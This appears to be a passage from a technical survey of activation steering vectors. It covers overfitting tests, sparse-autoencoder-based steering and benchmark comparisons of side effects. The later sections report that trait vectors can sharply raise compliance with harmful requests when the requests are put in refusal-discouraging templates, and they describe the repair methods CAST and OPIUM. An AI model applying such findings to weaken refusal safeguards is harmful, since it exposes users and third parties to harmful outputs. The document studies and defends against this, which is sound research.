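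The random seed can also produce effects that look like properties of the model. Clark's steering often worked better in one direction, for instance towards honesty, which could suggest that the model is inherently harder to steer the other way. But over 500 runs, only 8% of questions showed the same asymmetry whatever the seed, so an asymmetry found with a single vector may come from its initialisation.

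Wollschläger and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for several refusal directions that work independently of one another. Their runs varied so much that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that scored best on validation prompts. The extra runs need little compute because training takes few steps. This method requires a separate set of test prompts, because the best of five validation scores tends to overestimate performance.

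Two vectors can also differ a lot and work equally well. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, two sets of vectors for the text-drawing task, trained on different kinds of images, had a cosine similarity of 0.33 and achieved the same gain. Low similarity between two runs is therefore only a reason to investigate further, and comparing the two steered models' outputs is a better test than comparing the vectors.

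A vector's effect also varies between prompts. With vectors from random draws, Bodin and colleagues needed a typical strength of 1 to make Tülu refuse one benchmark's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and 5 to make it refuse ordinary instructions. A single strength therefore steers some prompts too much and others too little. Studies they cite also found mean-difference vectors that push some inputs in the opposite of the intended direction, which an average over prompts can hide.

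### Testing for each failure

Each failure passes some test that researchers commonly use, so it takes several tests to rule out all four.

| Failure | Test that it passes | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Loss on the training texts | Loss on new texts; unrelated prompts, to see whether phrases from the training texts appear |
| Style or format shortcut | New examples from the same source | Examples from a different source, graded on the behaviour itself |
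| Unnatural activations | A loss computed on activations | Changes in the model's answers; the length of steered activations compared with ordinary ones |
| Broken text | Loss under teacher forcing | Text that the steered model writes, at several strengths |

To reveal overfitting, held-out data have to differ from the training data in the features that training may have overfit to. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* did this by using recordings from other speakers. For concept steering, the equivalent is to hold out whole topics and use a different model to write the test answers.

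Tests on new prompts should also measure relevance and fluency, as well as whether the target concept appears. Yang and colleagues trained vectors on English examples and tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The target concept often still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

Reversing the sign of a vector is a quick check on whether it represents the behaviour. If adding the vector makes the model refuse more and subtracting it makes the model refuse less, it probably lies along a direction the model uses for refusal. If the text becomes incoherent both ways, the vector is probably just a large disturbance. The test is weaker for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, because ordinary answers don't mention it and subtracting the vector has nothing to remove. Clark's results also show that a vector can work well in one direction only because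 of its seed.

Comparing a trained vector with random vectors of the same length separates the effect of length from the effect of direction. If the random vectors damage the text as much as the trained one does, the length is the problem. But random directions usually do very little, so having more effect than a random vector is only weak evidence that the trained vector is good.

A vector built from the same examples with the wrong labels is a harder control. Yang and colleagues build one by splitting a concept's training examples at random into two groups and taking the difference of their means. It shows how much of an effect comes from the texts in general rather than from the concept. Anything fitted to activations has a related problem. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that with few examples and thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate two groups perfectly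 even when the data are only noise. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is then no evidence that a direction means anything.

The same idea would work for trained vectors. A researcher can swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of a preference dataset's pairs and train again. No consistent behaviour fits the swapped data, so a vector can reach a low loss only by memorising individual pairs. If the loss falls nearly as far as it did on the original data, the dataset is too small for that vector or training ran for too many epochs.

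## Does building the vector from a sparse dictionary of features help?

One way to limit what a steering vector can learn from a few dozen texts is to build it from a few existing directions, so that training sets only how much of each to add. Sparse autoencoders supply such directions, many of them labeled, so the finished vector may also be interpretable.

A sparse autoencoder is a network whose encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $a(h)$, most of them zero, and whose decoder adds up the matching directions to approximate $h$:

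$$a(h) = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D\,a(h) + c.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each column of the dictionary $D$ is one feature's direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses the training loss $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \beta\|a(h)\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used dictionaries with 131,000 features, of which only about 10 are active on a typical token. People or language models label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

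### Training the coefficients

To build a steering vector from the dictionary, a researcher freezes $D$, writes $v = Dz$ and trains the coefficients $z$:

$$\min_z \; L_{\text{target}}(Dz) + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary usually has far more features than an activation has entries, so almost any vector can be built with some choice of $z$. Suppose the features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The vector $(5,4)$ is five times the first plus four times the second, which gives $z$ an L1 norm of 9. It is also two times the first plus five times the third, which gives an L1 norm of 7. Both choices produce the same steering vector, so without the penalty they have the same loss.

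The usual way to apply an L1 penalty is soft-thresholding. After each gradient step, the code moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount $\tau$ and stops at zero:

$$z_i \leftarrow \text{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau,\, 0).$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the coefficients $(0.9, 0.05, -0.3)$ become $(0.8, 0, -0.2)$. An L2 penalty that shrinks every coefficient by a tenth would give $(0.81, 0.045, -0.27)$, with none reaching zero. Under plain gradient descent, $\tau$ equals $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the penalty weight. A feature's coefficient is nonzero at the end of training only if increasing its magnitude would still lower the target loss at a rate of $\lambda$. Adding the L1 term to the loss and running Adam works less well, because small coefficients tend to jitter around zero without settling there.

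Soft-thresholding also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero. In the example, the first coefficient was three times as large as the last before the step and four times as large afterwards. A larger steering factor can restore the vector's length but not the original ratio. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the features, then retrain their coefficients without it.

### Why not penalise the vector's own entries?

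An L1 penalty on the entries of $v$ would also produce zeros, but they would mean little. The layers read the residual stream through matrices, so rotating every activation and adjusting those matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. But the rotation would change the L1 norm. For example, rotating the vector $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41 while its length and its effect on the model stay the same. The penalty would therefore favour directions that happen to line up with the coordinates. Adam treats each coordinate separately during training, so the coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary, but there is little reason to expect a topic or a tone to occupy only a few of them.

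A dictionary replaces these coordinates with directions fitted to the activations. The choice of dictionary still matters, because autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

### What sparsity should gain, and what it costs

Building the vector from dictionary features is expected to make it easier to interpret, since a vector made of ten labelled features can be described by their labels. It is also expected to reduce entanglement. Yu and colleagues point out that wanted and unwanted behaviours can share the same coordinates, so they fit their vectors in the feature space of a transcoder.

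Sparsity should also reduce overfitting. Choosing 10 features out of 16,384 takes about 118 bits, and giving each one of 32 strengths takes another 50. The total of 168 bits is less than half of the 360 needed to store the 100-token concept text from the earlier example, so such a vector couldn't memorise even one training text. It could still learn a shortcut if the dictionary has a feature for the style of the texts.

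The main drawback is that the dictionary may lack the concept. If the best direction for a behaviour is $(3, 4)$ and the closest available feature is $(1, 0)$, the best approximation is $(3, 0)$, which leaves out 64% of the squared length.

Reconstruction error is a related problem when the researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, which loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture unless the researcher adds the error back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. Adding $Dz$ to the activation avoids the problem because it involves no reconstruction.

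Encoding a finished dense vector to find out what it contains can also be misleading, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). One reason is that the encoder produces only non-negative coefficients. If the only feature is $(1, 0)$, the vector $(-3, 0)$ would get a coefficient of zero, even though all it does is subtract that feature. An earlier method starts from the encoder's coefficients and then refines them by optimisation.

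### When a feature's label doesn't describe its effect

The simplest dictionary method picks the feature whose label matches the target and adds its direction. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found that the effect can be quite different from what the label suggests. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next in such text. Steering with another feature, active on the word "say", made a feature for "hello" more active.

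They therefore used the dictionary to measure the effects of steering, in a method called SAE-targeted steering:

1. They added a vector at layer 12 and had the model write short texts.
2. They ran these texts back through the model and recorded how much more or less active each of 16,384 features was than on unsteered text.
3. They repeated this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear function that predicts the changes from the vector.
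4. For a target feature, they took the direction with the largest predicted increase and subtracted a correction for changes that the function predicts whatever the vector.

The result is an ordinary dense vector. Chalnev and colleagues tested it on nine topics, such as weddings and London, and scored the text by multiplying a topic grade by a coherence grade, each between 0 and 1. The table gives the average score at the best strength for each topic.

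| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Mean difference | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |

Much of the targeted vector's lead on the smaller model comes from two topics. It scored 0.538 on London, against 0.048 for the mean difference, and 0.543 on weddings, against 0.177. On the larger model, the mean difference did best on four of the nine topics. That model's dictionary had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The resulting vector scored 0.314, still the best of the three methods.

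Solving directly for a vector that should raise the target feature and leave all others unchanged did much worse, averaging only 0.120 on Gemma-2-2B. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that their simpler rule already accounts for side effects, because they set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. Directions that disturb many features reached that increase at a low strength, so their measured effect on any one feature was small.

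### YaPO: preference training in the dictionary

Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, trained the coefficients themselves with BiPO's preference loss. Their edit changes the encoder's coefficients, cuts off negative values and adds the difference to the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + D\big[\max(a(h) + \alpha z,\, 0) - a(h)\big].$$

Because of the cutoff at 0, the steering vector can vary with a token's feature activations. If a feature has an activation of 0.2 and a trained coefficient of 0.5, adding at full strength raises the activation to 0.7, but subtracting lowers it only to 0. On a token where the feature is inactive, subtracting does nothing.

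Bounhar and colleagues call their vectors sparse, but their stated loss has no sparsity penalty. They use only weight decay, which doesn't set coefficients to zero. Some sparsity may come from the cutoff. All coefficients start at zero, and under the usual convention a feature that is never active on the training texts gets no gradient, so its coefficient stays at zero. Thousands of the roughly 65,000 coefficients could still be nonzero.

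They tested the method on questions about everyday life in 15 countries and regions, where the right answer depends on local custom. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged by language, when some prompts named the country and others didn't. A language model graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

| Language | Choice: unsteered | Choice: mean difference | Choice: BiPO | Choice: YaPO | Open: unsteered | Open: BiPO | Open: YaPO |
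|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7% | 46.1% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8% | 38.2% | 29.2% | 39.3% | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 24.1% | 41.0% | 28.9% | 41.7% | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0% | 50.2% | 32.3% | 56.8% | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

On multiple-choice questions, YaPO beat dense BiPO in every language, by up to 24 points, though the untrained mean difference came close to YaPO in Spanish and Portuguese. On open-ended answers, BiPO did better in three of the five languages, and in English YaPO did worse than no steering. On Gemma-2-9B, BiPO was slightly ahead on the Arabic multiple-choice questions (26.5% against 25.6%), but Bounhar and colleagues didn't tune either method's steering strength there.

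These tests provide little evidence about off-target damage. MMLU accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unsteered 57.6% for every method, dense or sparse. YaPO scored slightly lower than BiPO in all four languages with reported scores (English, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi).

YaPO also trained faster. Its loss fell below 0.1 in fewer than 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues credit cleaner gradients from disentangled features. Another possible reason is that Adam changes each parameter by a nearly constant amount per step. If many of the 65,000 coefficients move at once, they can shift the activation much further than the 2,304 entries of a dense vector can at the same learning rate. Training the dense vector with a higher learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

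### Solving for the coefficients

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids gradient training altogether. The method, DESSIRT, compares how often each feature is active in a set of target texts with how often it is active in the texts from which steering starts. It measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of rates match, and approximates the effect of adding $Dz$ by a quadratic formula:

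$$J(z) \approx J(0) + t^\top z + \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z.$$

The vector $t$ gives the initial change in the gap for each feature, and $Q$ describes how the features' effects curve and overlap. For a chosen set of features $S$, the best coefficients are

$$z_S = -Q_{SS}^{-1}\, t_S,$$

where the subscripts keep only the rows and columns for $S$. Take two features with

$$t = \begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

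The features would get coefficients of 1 and 0.5 separately, but together they get 1 and 0 because the first already contributes everything the second would. DESSIRT builds the set by repeatedly adding the feature that lowers $J$ most.

The formula has no L1 term to shrink the coefficients, and it can give a feature an enormous coefficient when the curvature is close to zero. To prevent this, Morise calculates how far each candidate would push the activity rates away from those of general text, and excludes candidates above a set limit. The limit applies only when a feature is added and doesn't constrain the finished vector. In the experiments, a higher limit didn't always strengthen the steering.

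In the test task, the model wrote a question about a given topic, and only steering determined the type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, with 100 features per vector, an average of 0.95 of the questions at layer 31 were of the intended type, across seven types. An existing dictionary method scored 0.88 and prompting scored 0.82. At layer 20, the two dictionary methods scored 0.87 and 0.86. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Morise reports the best strength and limit for each type. The comparison does not include a dense trained vector.

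In a separate safety experiment, Morise inspected the ten most influential features in a vector built to make Llama-3.1-8B respond more safely to jailbreak prompts. Four were active on harmful content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six were active on conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", and the vector's purpose would be hard to guess from their labels alone.

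### Selected features against dense vectors

AxBench allows a direct comparison between one labelled feature and a dense vector. The RePS scores come from Wu and colleagues, who took the other two columns from the original benchmark.

| Model and layer | One feature | Mean difference | Dense vector trained with RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.606 |
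| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.322 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.624 |

Concepts missing from the dictionary can't explain the low scores in the first column, because AxBench took its concepts from the labels of dictionary features. The labels themselves may be the cause. A language model wrote them from the texts on which each feature is active, and the month feature shows how poorly such a label can describe the feature's effect.

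Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by replacing the labels. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B's dictionaries to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. They fixed each chosen feature at a constant value on every token and tuned that value separately for each feature.

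On several of the sites, the selected features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but below prompting. On the concept grade alone, most of the gap to prompting disappeared. Removing the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from better matching. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with features as "an exercise in *controlled* damage of the subject model" and as less useful in production.

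Their result doesn't show that selected features match dense vectors. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LoRA trained with cross-entropy scored 0.578 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, well below the RePS vector's 0.892, although their LoRA may differ from the AxBench baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen also used different concepts, keeping the tags that fitted a feature well, whereas someone who wants a particular behaviour can't choose it to suit the dictionary. The simpler tags also made prompting work better.

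None of these scores comes from a vector whose coefficients were trained in the dictionary. The one-feature method sets only the strength, while RePS trains thousands of numbers on 72 pairs of responses, so the gap between 0.191 and 0.892 reflects training at least as much as the choice of basis. Neither Bounhar and colleagues nor Morise used AxBench. Because $Dz$ can reproduce almost any dense vector, training all the coefficients without a penalty should be able to match a dense vector's training loss. Any benefit on new prompts would have to come from sparsity or from a different training path. A fair test would train a dense vector, an unpenalised $z$ and an L1-penalised $z$ with the same loss, pairs and tuning budget, then compare their off-target damage at equal steering strength.

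## Which choices reduce off-target damage in direct comparisons?

The same steering factor can have a weak effect on the target behaviour with one vector and a strong effect with another, so comparing two vectors at equal factors doesn't match their effect on that behaviour. For short vectors, the KL approximation predicts that damage grows with the square of the factor.

| Vector | Factor | Gain in concept grade | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
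|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 2 points |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 6 points |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 8 points |

A does more damage than B when their steering effects are matched, which takes a factor of 2 for A and 1 for B. When both use a factor of 1, A loses a third as much accuracy as B. It also loses less accuracy per unit of steering effect, at 5 points against 7.5.

A researcher applies each vector at many steering factors, plots off-target damage against the intended effect, and compares the curves at the same effect. The curves can cross, so comparing them at one effect size isn't enough. The comparison is easiest when one method has a larger effect and does less damage.

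### Eleven side effects at once

Yang and colleagues built their evaluation suite, SteerScope, around such curves. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, most of them at 14 factors. The factors ranged from 2 to 50 for RePS, from 0.04 to 1 for a method that rotates activations, and up to 500 for another, so comparing methods at the same factor would have been meaningless.

They measured how strongly the answers expressed the target concept and how much steering changed eleven other scores:

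- Answer quality: relevance to the instruction, fluency, and IFEval, a set of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check.
- Abilities: general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE) and the easiest problems from the MATH benchmark.
- Safety and reliability: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, TruthfulQA, and two measures of social bias.

The composite score averages the losses after dividing each by the range of its measure:

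$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{\text{range of measure } j}.$$

A fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 adds as much to the composite as a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50%. Because the composite is an average, it can change little even when one measure collapses. For example, the near-total loss of arithmetic that Bao and colleagues saw with full-sequence vectors would add only 0.08.

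For methods with an adjustable factor, damage generally rose with the strength of the concept. Methods without optimization, such as the mean difference, generally had worse trade-offs between the two than trained methods. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because gradient training gets feedback from the task, whereas computing a direction from activation statistics does not directly limit how behaviour changes.

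No activation method beat the main prompting baseline, in which a language model writes a short steering prompt for each concept. The strongest, A-PSR, had a larger effect than prompting but did more damage. It raised the concept grade by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12.

That result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of the draws on each model, no other method both produced the concept more strongly and did less damage than prompting. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore do better with another method.

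### Pairs with nearly the same effect

The suite's test of English and foreign-language prompts also allows a rough matched comparison. The table groups the English results for Gemma-2-9B by gain in concept grade, with gains and losses measured relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
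| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |

Four methods gained between 1.22 and 1.25, but ReFT-r1 lost nearly three times as much relevance as S-PSR. A-PSR and RePS had almost the same effect, but RePS lost more than three times as much relevance as A-PSR. The prompt's advantage also depends on its wording, because a fixed sentence telling the model to mention the concept reduced relevance more than A-PSR did.

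PSR trains a direction together with a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. S-PSR applies this at one layer and A-PSR at every layer, with the same training settings. On both models, A-PSR had a larger effect than S-PSR and lost less relevance and fluency. This is some of the clearest evidence in the suite about a single design choice, though it may not hold for fixed vectors, which have no gate.

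Training a steering vector doesn't guarantee a good trade-off. On Gemma-2-9B, a vector trained with cross-entropy gained only 0.19 and lost 0.70 of relevance. Adding a sparse autoencoder feature chosen by an automatic test gained the same 0.19 but lost 0.25 of relevance.

The suite provides little evidence about which loss is best because the training settings also differed. The cross-entropy vectors were trained for 3 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.01, and the RePS vectors for 18 passes at 0.04 or 0.08. Comparing ReFT-r1 with the cross-entropy vector on the smaller model comes closest to isolating the effect of a penalty. Both used the same learning rate and number of passes, but ReFT-r1 added an L1 penalty and a second objective, detecting the concept. Their gains were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.71, and ReFT-r1 lost less relevance (0.32 against 0.54) and less fluency (0.21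 against 0.35). Either addition could have caused the difference.

Among the methods that steer activations, LoReFT, RePS, PSR, HyperSteer and FLAS also trained an intervention on example responses. Three others fitted classifiers to activations, and eight used no optimization. The listed settings include no retain set, and the only regularization is dropout and weight decay of at most 0.01, apart from the L1 term in ReFT-r1 and a divergence term in FLAS. The suite therefore can't show whether a KL penalty would close the gap with prompting.

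The choice of layer and the noise in the grading also matter. All single-layer methods acted at layer 20, about halfway through the larger model but three quarters of the way through the smaller one. RePS and cross-entropy had both scored better on the smaller model at layer 10 in Wu and colleagues' tests. In AxBench's earlier check, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human scores, about the same as the agreement between human raters (0.57).

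At low strength, some steering vectors raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, which is unrelated to their steering targets. Reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the effect depended on the direction of the disturbance as well as its size. Testing at only one low strength could make a vector wrongly appear harmless.

### Forecasting what else will change

Measuring every side effect takes many steered answers, so predicting side effects would help in choosing which ones to test. Ong and colleagues measured how vectors for one behaviour changed 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each mean-difference vector, they found the widest range of scaling factors that kept the text coherent. They sampled answers at five factors in that range, fitted a straight line to each behaviour's score, and expressed the side effect as the total change across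 the range.

Significant side effects typically changed scores by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. One pattern explained about 64% of the variation: vectors that made the model show more initiative also made it explain more and write less concisely, and vectors that reduced initiative did the opposite. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

Cosine similarity between the vectors predicted these changes poorly. Even its best variant explained at most 23% of the variation. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, steering toward one trait raised the other, but steering toward the other lowered the first. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, a vector for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but a vector for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict these opposite effects because it has the same value whichever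 vector is used for steering.

Ong and colleagues instead use two linear tools fitted on unsteered text. A matrix $W$ predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe $r_B$ estimates behaviour B from the later activations. The forecast effect of vector $v_A$ on B is

$$\hat{M}_{AB} = (W v_A)\cdot r_B.$$

With two entries, take

$$v_A = r_A = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_B = r_B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

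Then $W v_A = (1, 1)$, so steering A raises B by 1, and $W v_B = (-1, 1)$, so steering B lowers A by 1. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, which would predict no effect in either direction.

The method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Fitting the tools took about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones.

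The forecasts were much weaker at ranking effects. Their average rank correlation with the measurements was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measurements. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour it affected. Averaging a behaviour's measured responses to other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast, but this requires having already steered the same model many times.

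A language model scored all the behaviours. Human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen selected behaviours, so the forecasts may partly predict the model's scoring biases. The study also covers only untrained vectors. The formula applies to any direction, but a trained vector can push activations into states that never occurred on the unsteered text, where $W$ is less likely to hold.

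### Safety as a separate kind of damage

A steering vector can make a model answer harmful requests without impairing its fluency or arithmetic. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested mean-difference vectors for traits not explicitly about refusal, such as sycophancy and openness, on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

Steering typically caused a change of less than 15 percentage points in the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered. When the requests were put in simple templates designed to discourage refusal, the share rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. Testing only plain requests can therefore miss most of the damage. Larger Qwen models changed more than smaller ones, although they were safer before steering.

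In five of the six models, the effect closely followed the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 under one of the templates. Vectors pointing against refusal made the model less safe, and those pointing towards it made the model safer. However, one of the safer vectors, which steered Qwen models against LGBTQ rights, also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

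Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Their study used different models, vectors and measures from Li and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues' statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, while Ong and colleagues steered with 47 to 52. Given the broader study's results, low similarity can't be relied on to show that a vector will leave refusal unaffected, even if similarity is informative for some vectors.

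Removing the overlap also helped less than expected from the correlations. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, which reduced the average change in safety by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the removed component.

### Repairing a finished vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train the direction to remove instead. Their method, CAST, is the one whose KL penalty covers only refusal words. It computes

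$$v^* = v - (v\cdot\hat{r})\,\hat{r},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the trained direction, and the general form then rescales $v^*$ to the length of $v$. The loss rewards refusals on harmful requests within two limits, one on departures from the original vector's intended effect and one on refusals of harmless requests, which mustn't rise above the unsteered level.

The method doesn't fix the weights of the two limits in advance. After each step, it updates each weight by

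$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda(L - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $L$ is the corresponding loss and $\varepsilon$ its limit. The weight grows while the vector breaks the limit and shrinks once it complies. This replaces a search over penalty weights with a choice of how much change to tolerate, which is easier to interpret.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over three steered behaviours and seven test conditions.

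| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The protection also held in the three of the seven conditions that were types of adversarial prompt CAST hadn't trained on. On average, the repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B.

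On Qwen2.5-14B, the repaired vectors kept only about 75% of the intended effect at full strength, so part of the improvement might come from weaker steering. With the factor raised to 1.5 times its usual value to compensate, the model answered harmful requests about 1 point less often than without steering, averaged over the seven conditions. The original vectors raised that rate by about 18 points at the usual factor. So weaker steering can't explain the repair, assuming the intended effect keeps rising with the factor.

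Li and Kasneci also removed each limit in turn, using a vector that makes Llama more willing to accept correction. The figures are changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points for requests and on a 0–10 scale for the behaviour.

| Vector | Harmful requests answered | Intended behaviour | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| CAST, both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
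| Without the limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| Without the limit on the intended effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

If the vectors were scored only on harmful requests, the last one would rank first, although it refuses half of the harmless requests. Each limit matters here, but the comparison covers only one behaviour on one model.

CAST's results show that a nearby vector has the same benefit with less harm. This is a weaker claim than Li and Kasneci's conclusion that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. Removing one well-chosen direction and rescaling can turn a vector to any direction less than 90 degrees away. For example, removing $(0, 1)$ from $(3, 4)$ leaves $(3, 0)$, which rescales to $(5, 0)$, and other choices of $\hat{r}$ give every direction in between. CAST is therefore closer to training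 a new vector, starting from the old one, than to removing a fixed flaw.

The same argument applies to their test of removing 2, 4 or 8 directions, which worked no better overall than removing one. Any vector left after removing several directions could also be left after removing just one, so the larger versions had no extra freedom. The differences between versions must come from training.

### Replacing the layer that receives the vector

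Yu and colleagues protect against off-target damage by training their transcoder with the KL penalty on harmful requests, without changing the steering method. The training also uses a temporary steering vector, and aims for the model to show the target behaviour when steered and to behave as before when steering is off. They then discard the temporary vector and fit a new one. This approach can't repair a finished vector, because the transcoder needs a vector of its own.

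The table compares target-only vectors with OPIUM, which adds a protection term when training the vector. "Target" is the average probability of the answer that favours accepting correction, and "harmful" is the share of harmful requests answered, both in percent.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B target | Gemma-3-4B harmful | Llama-3.1-8B target | Llama-3.1-8B harmful | Gemma-3-12B target | Gemma-3-12B harmful |
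|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unsteered | 77.1 | 11.4 | 76.7 | 17.2 | 73.2 | 10.9 |
| Target-only vector | 79.7 | 42.5 | 74.1 | 20.4 | 82.0 | 35.0 |
| OPIUM vector | 80.7 | 38.9 | 80.8 | 17.4 | 81.4 | 26.3 |
| New layer, unsteered | 78.5 | 10.9 | 79.3 | 16.3 | 78.2 | 11.1 |
| New layer, target-only vector | 79.6 | 14.4 | 84.7 | 15.4 | 84.1 | 12.9 |

Every steered condition used a factor of 2, but the target columns show that the effects did not always match. On Gemma-3-4B, the target-only vector had nearly the same effect on both versions of the model, and the new layer removed about 90% of the added harm. On the other two models, steering had a larger effect and caused less harm with the new layer.

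Some of that larger effect doesn't come from steering. With no vector at all, the new layer raised the target score on Gemma-3-12B by 5 points, almost half of the total gain of 11. The new layer had learned some of the behaviour that the vector was meant to add, so turning steering off doesn't restore the original model unless you also put back the original MLP.

### Preventing damage or repairing it

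The OPIUM rows are the closest test here of protecting behaviour while training the vector. OPIUM removed nearly all the added harm on Llama, but only 36% on Gemma-3-12B and 12% on Gemma-3-4B. Yu and colleagues trained the vectors at a steering factor of 1 and used them at 2, which may partly explain the smaller reductions on Gemma. CAST's protection held at three times its training factor on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, and at six times on Qwen2.5-14B.

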